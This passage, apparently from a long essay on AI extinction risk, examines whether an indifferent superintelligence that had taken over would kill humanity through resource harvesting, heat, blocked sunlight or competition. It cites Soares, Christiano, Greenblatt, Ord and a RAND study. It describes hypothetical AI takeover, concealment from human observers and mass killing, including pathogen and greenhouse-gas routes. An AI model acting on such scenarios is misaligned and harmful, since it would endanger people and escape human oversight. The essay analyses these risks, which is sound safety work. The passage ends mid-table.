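Soares would say that this is the wrong comparison. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, as in his theorem with Benson-Tilsen, an indifferent AI harvests any source that yields more energy than it takes to collect. A human body might just pass that test, since it contains about 600 megajoules, as much as 18 liters of gasoline, and a machine could collect someone nearby using less energy than that. But a solar panel would be a better source, since one square meter of ordinary panel produces 600 megajoules of electricity in about six months. The world's 8 billion people live on every continent and would run away, so their atoms are hardly "conveniently located", as Bostrom described them. The atoms themselves would give an AI little reason to kill anyone, though it might process bodies along with everything else in a place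 it was already clearing.

### Burning everything alive

The whole biosphere is a more serious source of fuel. Soares recalls that burning a square meter of it yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square meter in a day, but warns that he has not done the calculation for years. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, provide most of the data needed to check this figure. They estimate the carbon in all living things and say that doubling it closely approximates their dry mass. Dry plant matter releases about 19 megajoules per kilogram when it burns. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square meter, including nights and cloudy periods, or 16 megajoules per square meter a day.

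| | Land | Whole planet |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon in living things | 470 billion tonnes | 550 billion tonnes |
| Dry mass | 940 billion tonnes | 1,100 billion tonnes |
| Energy per square meter of surface | 120 megajoules | 41 megajoules |
| Equivalent in sunlight | 7.5 days | 2.6 days |

The figure Soares gave from memory is fairly accurate for land but about four times too high for the planet as a whole, because the sea covers most of the surface and contains only 6 billion tonnes of living carbon. The planetary total also includes microbes deep underground, which would hardly be worth digging up.

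The value of a week of sunlight to an AI depends on how large its industry has become. Rosenberg and colleagues put the power used by human transport at about 4 trillion watts, a third of the energy that reaches final users. Including losses in power stations and refineries, people use about 20 trillion watts. The energy in life on land could power an industry of that size for 28 years. But the world's proven coal reserves contain somewhat more energy and are much easier to collect than forests and grass, so an AI in a hurry would probably start with coal.

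If an AI burned the biosphere, people would starve rather than suffocate, because the fire would use up only about 0.1 percent of the oxygen in the air. Crops make up about 2 percent of plant biomass, so an AI could leave the fields alone and still burn nearly all the rest. In his reply to Soares, Christiano accepts that an AI could develop slightly faster by harvesting the biosphere, but he calls the gain a rounding error compared with the effects of rapid industrial growth.

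### Farmland and waste heat

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe how industrial growth might kill people without anybody intending it. In their scenario, robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and become the main producers and customers. In region after region, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines increases. People protest, but they have no money or votes, and the machines kill those who turn violent. Most of the rest starve within a few years after the world gives up on agriculture.

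This scenario is economically plausible. Each year, a square meter of average wheat field yields about 5 megajoules of food, while a square meter of solar panel in average sunlight yields about 1,200 megajoules of electricity. Machines that had no use for wheat could easily outbid people for the land. The scenario doesn't require exotic technology or a single dominant AI. However, the machines would need to outnumber and overpower people by the time food runs short, so it still depends on something like premise 1.

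Solar panels could go in deserts first, since deserts are sunnier and little grows there. But a growing industry would eventually run out of desert. By the time it used about 30 times as much energy as people do now, which is only five doublings, it would need panels over an area equal to all the world's cropland.

Energy from fusion, or from collectors in space that beam it down, takes up much less land but adds heat that the Earth would not otherwise have received. Panels on the ground add far less heat, because most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. The size of the effect follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law, under which a warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature (its temperature above absolute zero, in kelvins).

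The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates the same amount back into space. Its average surface temperature is 288 kelvins, or 15°C. If the greenhouse effect keeps its present strength, warming the surface to 298 kelvins requires additional heat of

240 × [(298/288)<sup>4</sup> − 1] ≈ 35 watts per square meter.

Over the Earth's 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square meters, that comes to 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, or about 900 times present human energy use. Energy use growing by 2 percent a year would take more than three centuries to reach this level. An industry that doubled every year would get there in ten years, because ten doublings would multiply energy use by 1,024.

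| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 5 | Ground-based solar power needs an area equal to all cropland |
| 280 times | 8 | Ground-based solar power needs an area equal to all dry land |
| 900 times | 10 | Heat from fusion or space power warms the Earth by 10°C |
| 11,000 times | 13 to 14 | The same sources bring the average surface temperature to 100°C |

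The last two rows leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapor that warm air holds, which traps more heat. Climate scientists usually expect about 3 degrees of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and on that basis roughly a third as much heat would cause 10 degrees of warming.

Ten degrees of warming would ruin most agriculture and make much of the tropics deadly, but some people could probably survive near the poles. Extinction from heat alone would require further growth. An AI would have some reason to stop earlier, because computers run more efficiently when they are cool. But chips commonly work at 80°C, which is far too hot for wheat, so a temperature suitable for computers could still kill people. Christiano considers this kind of climate damage much more important than the better-known danger of an AI enclosing the Sun, although he thinks avoiding this damage might delay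 the AI only briefly.

### Blocking the Sun and taking the Earth apart

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical cloud of collectors, each in its own orbit around the Sun, that together capture most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might build something like this. An AI with an open-ended goal would have a strong reason to try to build one, because the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly 19 trillion times the power people use, and nearly all of it now escapes into space.

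The AI could build the swarm without using the Earth's matter. If Mercury were spread evenly over a sphere as wide as its orbit, it would provide nearly 8 kilograms of material per square meter, a little less than a square meter of present-day solar panel weighs. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in 80 minutes.

Collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth is would endanger people by shading the planet. A swarm that evenly covered half of the sky as seen from the Sun would block half of our sunlight. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, and again ignoring feedbacks, the Earth's average temperature would fall from 15°C to about −31°C. Blocking 10 percent of sunlight would cool the planet by more than 7 degrees, slightly more than the difference between the present climate and the last ice age.

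Soares writes that a Dyson sphere would make the biosphere freeze over, but this depends on where the collectors send their waste heat. Almost all the energy they capture turns into heat, which they have to radiate away. If collectors inside the Earth's orbit radiated it equally in every direction, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared. It would stay warm, but plants cannot photosynthesize with infrared at these wavelengths, so crops would fail in the dark. If the AI directed its waste heat elsewhere, the planet would freeze. People would lose their food either way, unless the AI left a gap in the swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth. How much the AI would lose by leaving that gap is one of the main questions in the dispute about small concern.

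Some people could survive without sunlight if they kept a source of power. One person needs 100 watts of food energy. If lamps turned half of their electricity into light, and crops stored 1 percent of that light as food, feeding that person would take 20 kilowatts of electricity. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant could then feed 50,000 people. Darkness would kill nearly everyone, but to cause extinction the AI would also have to take the power stations or stop people from maintaining them.

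Dismantling the Earth would leave no refuge. The energy needed to pull a uniform sphere apart against its own gravity is 3*GM*<sup>2</sup>/5*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass and *R* the radius. For a sphere with the Earth's mass and radius, this is 2.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules. The Earth's dense core raises the true figure to about 2.5 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, roughly the Sun's output in a week.

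The estimate of a week assumes that the AI already controls the Sun's entire output. With only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, taking the planet apart would take more than 40 million years. An AI would therefore need a Dyson swarm or something equally powerful first, and most people would presumably be dead by then. Lifting a kilogram from the Earth's surface into space also takes at least 63 megajoules, compared with 9 for a kilogram from Mercury. But the Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted as much rock and metal as possible would still have a reason to use it.

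### Machines that copy themselves

Building a Dyson swarm would require a self-replicating industry, in which machines mine, refine and assemble everything needed to make more machines. If such an industry started with 1,000 tonnes of equipment, it would need about 58 doublings to turn all of Mercury into collectors. That would take about 58 years at one doubling a year, or just under five years at one a month.

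Human industry already replicates itself in this sense, since people use machines to build the factories that make more machines. The world economy has been doubling roughly every two or three decades. An AI would have to do the same without people, which is a problem of robotics and organization and requires no new physics. How much faster an AI's industry could grow is much harder to estimate.

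Bacteria show that self-replicating molecular machines can be tiny and fast. A single *Escherichia coli* weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and in a rich broth it can copy itself in 20 minutes. If it and its descendants kept up that pace, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. They never do, because they run out of food. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of the world's bacteria by mass live deep underground, where replacing that mass takes several months to thousands of years. Bacteria therefore also show that a shortage of energy or materials can quickly slow such machines down.

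The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed something much more ambitious in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). His "assemblers" would hold reactive molecules in the right position to bond, and could build a huge range of products atom by atom, including more assemblers. This is the molecular nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, objected in 2001 that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of them. He argued that the fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

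Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, already assemble molecules precisely without them. In 2003, Smalley pointed out that enzymes work in water, and that this chemistry cannot produce steel or a silicon chip. Drexler replied that his machines would position molecules mechanically, without water. The US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would be.

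Smalley's argument about fingers seems to fail, since cells do what he said was impossible. His argument about water is better, because bacteria are good evidence that wet machinery made of proteins is possible but much weaker evidence for dry machinery made of diamond. A commenter on Soares's post similarly argues that claims about disassembling people for atoms depend on extremely efficient dry nanotechnology being possible. The commenter says such nanotechnology may be impossible even for a superintelligence, just as intelligence cannot get around the laws of thermodynamics or the speed of light.

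Physical limits are not much of an obstacle to spreading panels, heating the planet or dismantling Mercury, since the calculations for these projects rely only on known physics. Time is a bigger difficulty, because some experiments are slow however clever the experimenter is. For example, if a new alloy has to last ten years in the heat of a reactor, the most convincing test takes ten years.

A superintelligence could still reduce the number of experiments and run more of them at once. Suppose that one recipe in a million works and each test takes a week. Testing them one after another could take 19,000 years. If better theory ruled out 99 percent of the recipes in advance and a thousand laboratories shared the rest, the search would take at most ten weeks. But no number of laboratories could bring it below one week, and extra laboratories help much less when each experiment depends on the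 result of the last. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent nanotechnology over a weekend, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do so in years or decades, if nanotechnology is possible at all.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The most systematic sceptical study of whether AI could physically cause human extinction is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, disease and climate change, and considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it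 would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

An AI probably could not kill everyone through nuclear war. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's farmland.

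The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But an AI could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. It would then have to hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

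People could survive ordinary global warming by moving toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave no habitable place on the planet. Vermeer calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

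In all three cases, the team concluded that extinction was not plausible unless somebody intended it. An AI would need to have human extinction as an objective, control key physical systems, be able to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. If every way of causing extinction required that objective, premise 5 would be false, because an indifferent AI by definition does not have it.

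As The Sociable relates it, the report's reason for the first requirement is that nobody could produce enough of the potent gases unintentionally, because the producer would have to hide the work from human observers. That reason holds only while the observers can stop the work. Once an AI is unopposed, as premise 1 states, it has no need for secrecy. Aluminum smelters and chip factories already release small amounts of such gases as waste. An industry a thousand times larger, with no regulators, might unintentionally release a lethal amount, depending on which processes it used and whether it captured the waste.

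The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to RAND's three methods, and that it could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else. One reader complained that the post gave no concrete example of another method. Loss of habitat is one, and RAND's reasons for optimism apply poorly to it, because being dispersed protects people from bombs and infections but not from a change in the whole planet's temperature or light.

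RAND's fourth requirement does apply to the byproduct argument. An AI that ruined the human habitat while it still needed people to repair its power stations would destroy itself as well. It would need robots that could maintain its industry before it did anything that killed most of the workforce.

### Which technologies the argument needs

Premise 5 therefore requires machines that can maintain and expand an industry without human labor, and enough energy to make it much larger than today's industry. It does not require Drexler's assemblers. Ordinary mines, factories and solar panels could cover the farmland or overheat the planet if they kept multiplying, and people already do every step of building and running them. The process would probably be slower without nanotechnology, but that is a problem for premise 1 rather than premise 5.

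The argument doesn't depend on a Dyson swarm either, as long as most of the growth happens on the Earth. But if the AI moved its industry into space after the first few doublings, perhaps because Mercury's metal was easier to lift and space had more sunlight, the Earth might stay habitable until the swarm blocked much of its sunlight, and people's survival would then depend on the swarm. Dismantling the Earth is the least necessary of these projects, since it comes last and needs the most power. It matters mainly because it could turn the death of nearly everyone into extinction, since a few thousand people with a working reactor might survive anything else the AI did by accident.

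## What sparing humanity would cost, and whether a little concern would be enough

An AI that could darken or overheat the Earth could also build its industry somewhere else, and many people expect it would. The Earth is a tiny part of the Solar System, so a superintelligence would lose very little by leaving it alone. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible often give this as a reason not to worry.

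Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers them with a calculation. The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches only the light that falls on a disc with the planet's radius. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the share is

(6.37 × 10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>2</sup> / [4 × (1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>)<sup>2</sup>] ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>,

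or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that enclosed the Sun in collectors and left a gap for the Earth would give up that share of its income. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Even if he threw $77 at random projects until he ran out of money, he could pay for only about 2.2 billion of them, and far more than 2.2 billion possible things cost $77.

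Yudkowsky intends the comparison to show only that Arnault can easily afford a $77 cookie but will buy it only if he has some reason to. This is correct, and it refutes the idea that the Solar System's size protects people whatever the AI wants. But the comparison is a poorer guide to how very rich agents treat things they value slightly. In 2019 Arnault's family and company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild Notre-Dame. If an AI cared about people a thousandth as much as Arnault cares about the cathedral, they would be fairly safe from it.

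An AI might also take a few gigawatts and stop, and then it would not need the Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that companies would not be satisfied with such an AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Superintelligences with modest goals would therefore do little to protect humanity unless nobody ever built an ambitious one.

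The If Anyone Builds It article *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* adds that the AI would start out on Earth, where the nearest coolant for its computers is the ocean and the nearest material for its first space probes is the planet itself. Even an AI that moved into space early would have to work to keep sunlight reaching the Earth. Solar collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth is would orbit faster, so a gap left between them to let sunlight through would drift out of line with the planet unless the AI kept adjusting it.

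People could survive on much less than the sunlight Earth now receives. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that 8 billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing everyone's food under lamps, at 20 kilowatts of electricity per person, would take 160 trillion watts, about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this amount is negligible, but say that the AI would give it up only if it preferred human survival to every other use of that power. Similarly, most people don't feed sugar to the nearest anthill, though they could easily afford to.

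### The price of a delay

The Earth's resources are most valuable to an AI early on, because it can use early machines to build later ones. Suppose the AI's industry doubles every month, and that keeping the planet habitable leaves it with half as much equipment when it moves into space. Its industry would then be one month behind where it would otherwise have been, and would stay one month behind however large it became. With only a thousandth as much equipment, it would be about ten months behind.

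A month's delay matters because the universe is expanding. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that nothing leaving the Earth today, even at the speed of light, could ever reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light-years away, because the space in between is growing too fast. This limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. The volume inside it depends on the cube of the radius, so a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the reachable volume, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. A month's delay loses a twelfth of that.

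| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| One hour | 1 part in 44 trillion |
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| One million years | 1 part in 5,000 |

Ord finds that the proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft traveling at 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light. The reachable region contains at least 10<sup>21</sup> stars, and by his figures the sunlight that falls on the Earth is about 5 parts in 10<sup>30</sup> of their combined output. For an AI with plans on that scale, the sunlight is trivial, and nearly everything it would lose by sparing people comes from the delay.

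By delaying a month, an AI would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, or more than 10 billion stars. A strictly indifferent AI would take those stars and let everyone die. An AI that gave human survival a weight of one part in 10 billion would wait, because it would lose only one part in 60 billion of its potential resources.

Ord argues that people should not rush into space, since a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by just one part in 5 billion. Bostrom similarly argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that although each year of delay in settling the universe wastes an enormous number of possible happy lives, improving the odds of settling it at all matters more than speed. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would have the same reason to be careful, and might well spend a month checking its first probes.

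These figures assume that the AI has no competition in space. If alien civilizations were also spreading at nearly the speed of light, and began about a billion light-years apart, they would take territory the AI could have reached first. The AI would then lose roughly one part in 300 million by waiting a year, or one part in 4 billion by waiting a month. These losses are about 15 times larger than in an empty universe, but still extremely small.

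### Christiano's reply to Soares

Christiano was also thinking mainly of delay when he guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by more like a month than a year. On MIRI's view of how fast AI will progress, which he finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days. Faster progress would therefore reduce what the AI loses by sparing people, because its industry would catch up sooner.

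Soares also thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever in case they built a rival superintelligence. Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion. Another commenter points out that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's metabolism.

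If an AI would give up this little by sparing humanity, almost any preference for or against human survival would matter more than that loss. Christiano therefore thinks Soares should have discussed whether an AI would care a tiny amount about people, which Christiano calls the crux of the issue.

Christiano thinks an AI would quite possibly care a little about humans. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and human societies would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, treat fictional characters well, or show respect to gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences will probably be messy too, and humans are a familiar subject to a system they created. Christiano could see the chance of an AI caring a little being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent. Humans are only one example of an intelligent species, and they evolved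 in groups where kindness was often useful, but they are still some evidence. Nobody has an example of an intelligent system that reliably cares only about its own project.

Soares replied that he had been answering a different question, namely why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would kill them. He added a sentence at the top of his post to make this clear. He acknowledged that the case for expecting everyone to die also requires AI not to care about people at all. The post asserts this without much argument, claiming that making an AI care even a tiny bit, once it is fully capable and has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend.

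One commenter objected that this distinction matters a great deal to the public, because most people care more about whether their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies, and Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that everyone would almost certainly die. The commenter compared this with telling people that everyone on Earth will die soon after the world misses a climate target. That is a fair complaint about the confidence of the public warnings, but it doesn't affect the argument about an indifferent AI. Soares still describes the danger as indifference rather than hostility. *Przestał odkładać na emeryturę ze strachu przed AI*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that he told The Atlantic's chief executive that an AI able to run an automated economy might eliminate people deliberately or let them die as machines transformed the planet.

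Soares and Christiano therefore disagree much less about the byproduct argument than about premise 2. Neither denies that an unopposed AI with no concern for people could kill them for very small gains. They also disagree about premise 1: Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, while Christiano worries more about AIs fighting each other.

### Caring in the right way

Soares conceded in the same exchange that it was "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He doubted that this would save anyone, because the AI might instead build an improved imitation of humanity, which he does not count as survival.

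The nematode paradise in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It illustrates the same doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will give us something only if it cares about us "in precisely the right way". Another of their imagined AIs grants every wish that fits within a small budget of matter and energy, so humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for its extinction. Yet another governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they come to hate it. Even an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever.

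Like the edited humans, people trapped in the same perfect day would still be alive, so more possible futures include human survival than are good for people. An AI with any interest in what people want could also ask them, and very few would say they wanted to die.

A commenter on Soares's post describes an even simpler kind of concern. An AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, as many people try to do with animals. Such an AI would have no wish to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming the ones who already exist, and it would treat a civilization of octopus people the same way. This seems much easier to learn by accident than the whole of human morality. But it would have to cover indirect harm, since plenty of people who would never hurt a squirrel have cut down a tree with a squirrel's nest in it.

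*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) predicts that an AI with slight concern for humanity would leave it alive and comfortable, with a tiny share of the universe and no chance of getting more. People treat farm animals badly because they want something from them. An AI that wanted nothing from people would have no such reason to make their lives miserable. It could run their planet extremely well, since doing so would take few resources beyond those it had already set aside.

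One reader calls this outcome fragile, because slightly less concern would mean extinction and slightly more would mean a real share of power. That seems wrong if sparing humanity would delay the AI by roughly a month. A weight of one part in 60 billion would then be just enough to save people, while a weight 60 million times larger, one part in a thousand, would still leave the AI with nearly everything.

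### Greenblatt's estimates

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is the most detailed attempt to put probabilities on this. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over and asks how many people die. He agrees with Soares that if the AIs had effectively all the power and no motive at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a byproduct of industrial expansion. But he finds it implausible that takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

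Greenblatt's definitions affect the results. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If an AI scans someone's brain and continues that person's mind as software (an "upload"), he counts the person as alive only if they agree to it or would accept it on reflection. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them so much, without their consent, that they become extremely different people.

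He considers three causes of death. AIs might kill people to gain or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. Industrial expansion might destroy what people need to live. Finally, the AIs might want people dead or want to alter them in a way that amounts to killing them, perhaps because training had given them strange preferences about humans.

A little concern for humans would mainly help against industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' long-run resources. The AIs could use even less by boiling the oceans and keeping people in shelters. Keeping people only as uploads might take around a trillionth, or even less. By Ord's figures, a billionth corresponds to a delay of five years and a trillionth to just under two days. An AI willing to give up a share between these two might therefore destroy the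 planet and still try to save everyone on it.

Greenblatt estimates about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. This includes the possibility that somebody else, such as an alien civilization, would reward them for doing so. He thinks there is about a 15 percent chance that the motive would not be enough, after allowing for the possibility that it is strong. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent. That leaves a 28 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, which he lowers to 25 percent because the AIs might not want to expand quickly.

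| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or altered | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No estimate, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row applies only if industrial expansion does not cause extinction. Greenblatt rounds the total chance of extinction to about 25 percent. If humanity survives, he expects an average of about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points to the expected share of deaths. He therefore expects about half of all people to die, on average across the possible outcomes. This differs from Christiano's 50 percent, which is the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths.

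All these figures are conditional on takeover. Someone who put the chance of takeover at 20 percent would multiply by 0.2 and get a 5 percent chance of extinction. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and his numbers have changed. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50 percent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, then revised it to about 20 percent.

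The gap between 25 and 15 percent in the first row represents cases where expansion kills a large share of people but not everyone. An AI that valued the survival of humanity, rather than of particular humans, might keep a few thousand people and not try to save the rest, even though each person uses so few resources. Similarly, human conservationists often try to save a species without trying to save every animal in it.

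### When a little concern is not enough

Even a short delay matters much more to an impatient AI. An AI that values resources 10 percent less for each year it has to wait for them would lose almost 0.9 percent of everything it wants if sparing people delayed it by a month, while a perfectly patient AI would lose one part in 60 billion. To spare people, the impatient AI would need to care about them roughly 500 million times as much as the patient AI would.

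Even slight impatience can cause trouble. Greenblatt describes an AI for which a month's delay would lose much more than a millionth of the value. A discount rate of about 0.0012 percent a year is enough for a month's delay to lose a millionth, and most people are far more impatient than that. He adds that impatient AIs would be less likely to take over, since much of the value might be gone by the time they succeeded. People could also more easily persuade them not to by offering something immediate.

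An AI unwilling to wait for people could still try to save them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests, in replies to readers, that the option requiring the fewest resources might be to digitize everyone and rebuild them when it was more convenient. An AI unwilling to use even that much could keep only human genetic data and the contents of the internet, and use them to start humanity again later. In that case everyone now alive would die, and whether humanity had become extinct would depend on whether the people who came afterwards counted as the same civilization.

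Competition between AIs has a similar effect. If two equally strong AIs double their industry every week, and one gets two days ahead, its industry becomes about 22 percent larger than the other's. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their strength, the leader gets 55 percent instead of 50. If both wait two days, they lose about one part in 900 billion. A two-day delay can therefore matter billions of times more to an AI that waits alone than to AIs that wait together.

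Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. His other main reasons are that weak AIs might kill a great many people while taking over, and that AIs might have preferences incompatible with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data center. He thinks it's possible that an AI would not care about people at all and would kill them incidentally for their resources, but less likely than any of these. Greenblatt instead attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, which contributes 15 of his 25 percentage points. But this category is broader than pure indifference, because it includes AIs that care a little but are impatient, in a race, or careless.

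An AI that cared slightly about people might still fail to act on that concern, because agents often neglect their smallest priorities. A man might gladly spend ten seconds saving a spider, yet never check his firewood for one before lighting the stove. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations basically never do a good job of pursuing tiny aims that need few resources and are unrelated to everything else they are doing. He thinks an AI planning a massive industrial expansion might do better, and considers it unlikely that one would understand its own slight concern for people but never act on it. That seems right, since an AI could hardly overlook the species that built it, but it would have to act before the damage was done.

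A critic who commented on Redwood Research's notes accepts most of this reasoning but rejects the 85 percent estimate, putting the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Most of that comes from possible dealings with aliens, and only about 1 percent from preferences the AI acquires in training. The critic argues that so much of alignment would have to go right for an AI to care about people themselves that it probably would not have taken over. In the critic's view, an AI that took over despite some success at alignment would more likely fill its computers with crude imitations of people praising its work.

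Changing 85 percent to 12 percent in Greenblatt's calculation, with everything else the same, raises the chance that people lack effective protection from 28 percent to about 90 percent. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from that one number. The critic's 1 percent seems too low, since present models already show some concern for people even though nobody has solved alignment. But that concern is unreliable, and nobody knows whether it would survive as a model became far more capable and reconsidered its goals, so it is also hard to be confident in 85 percent.

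The critic also gives an example of an AI with a small concern for people. It scores killing one person as −1, a star that humans control as +10, and a star that it controls itself as +1,000. Killing all 8 billion people would therefore be as bad for it as losing control of 8 million stars. The critic concludes that such an AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive, but give them nothing beyond what they needed.

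Ord's figures suggest that the AI would not keep humanity alive if doing so meant waiting a month. A month's delay would lose it more than 10 billion stars, over a thousand times what it would give up for everyone alive, so it would wait less than half an hour. The AI in this example values each person at a fixed amount, whereas Christiano and Greenblatt usually describe concern as a share of the AI's resources, so the amount it would give up grows as its resources do.

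The more resources an AI can reach, the more it loses by delaying its expansion to spare humanity, because a month's delay loses the same fraction of 20 billion galaxies as of 20. Greater resources therefore don't make the delay easier to accept, as they would if the loss were fixed. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people could accept a month's delay however much it owned. But if it valued each person at a fixed amount, such as a thousandth of a star, it would be more likely to let them die the more stars it could reach.

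## Whether humans would be worth keeping for their usefulness

A strictly indifferent AI could still have practical reasons to keep people alive, just as a farmer who feels nothing for his oxen feeds them as long as he needs them to pull the plow. Premise 6 is that a superintelligence would have no such reasons. People who reject this premise usually think the AI would need human workers, gain from trading with humans, or expect somebody else to reward it for sparing them.

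### Power stations, chips and repairs

AI systems currently depend on people for nearly everything. Gas-fired power stations need a constant supply of fuel, and most nuclear reactors need refueling every 18 months to two years. If 5 percent of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in under 14 years. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. The suppliers' workers need food, roads and hospitals, so an AI could not keep itself running with only a few hundred captive engineers.

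This protects people only until machines can do the same work. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, according to a commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. People had nothing against horses, but cars and tractors did their work better. The number has since risen to more than 6 million. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around because some people enjoy having them, which is a matter of concern rather than usefulness.

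An AI that still needed people would have a good reason to behave well while they built the machines that would replace them. Companies would probably be willing to help, since robots that could run a mine or a chip factory would be worth a lot of money.

Dependence on humans is also hard to reconcile with premise 1. If workers can stop an AI by refusing to refuel its power stations, they can oppose it. By the time nobody could oppose it, the AI would probably have its own robots or be able to force people to work. If it relied on forced labor, it would keep people only until it had robots to replace them.

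### Hot dogs, buns and land

Some people expect trade to protect humans even after AI does every job better than people do. They rely on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
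|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
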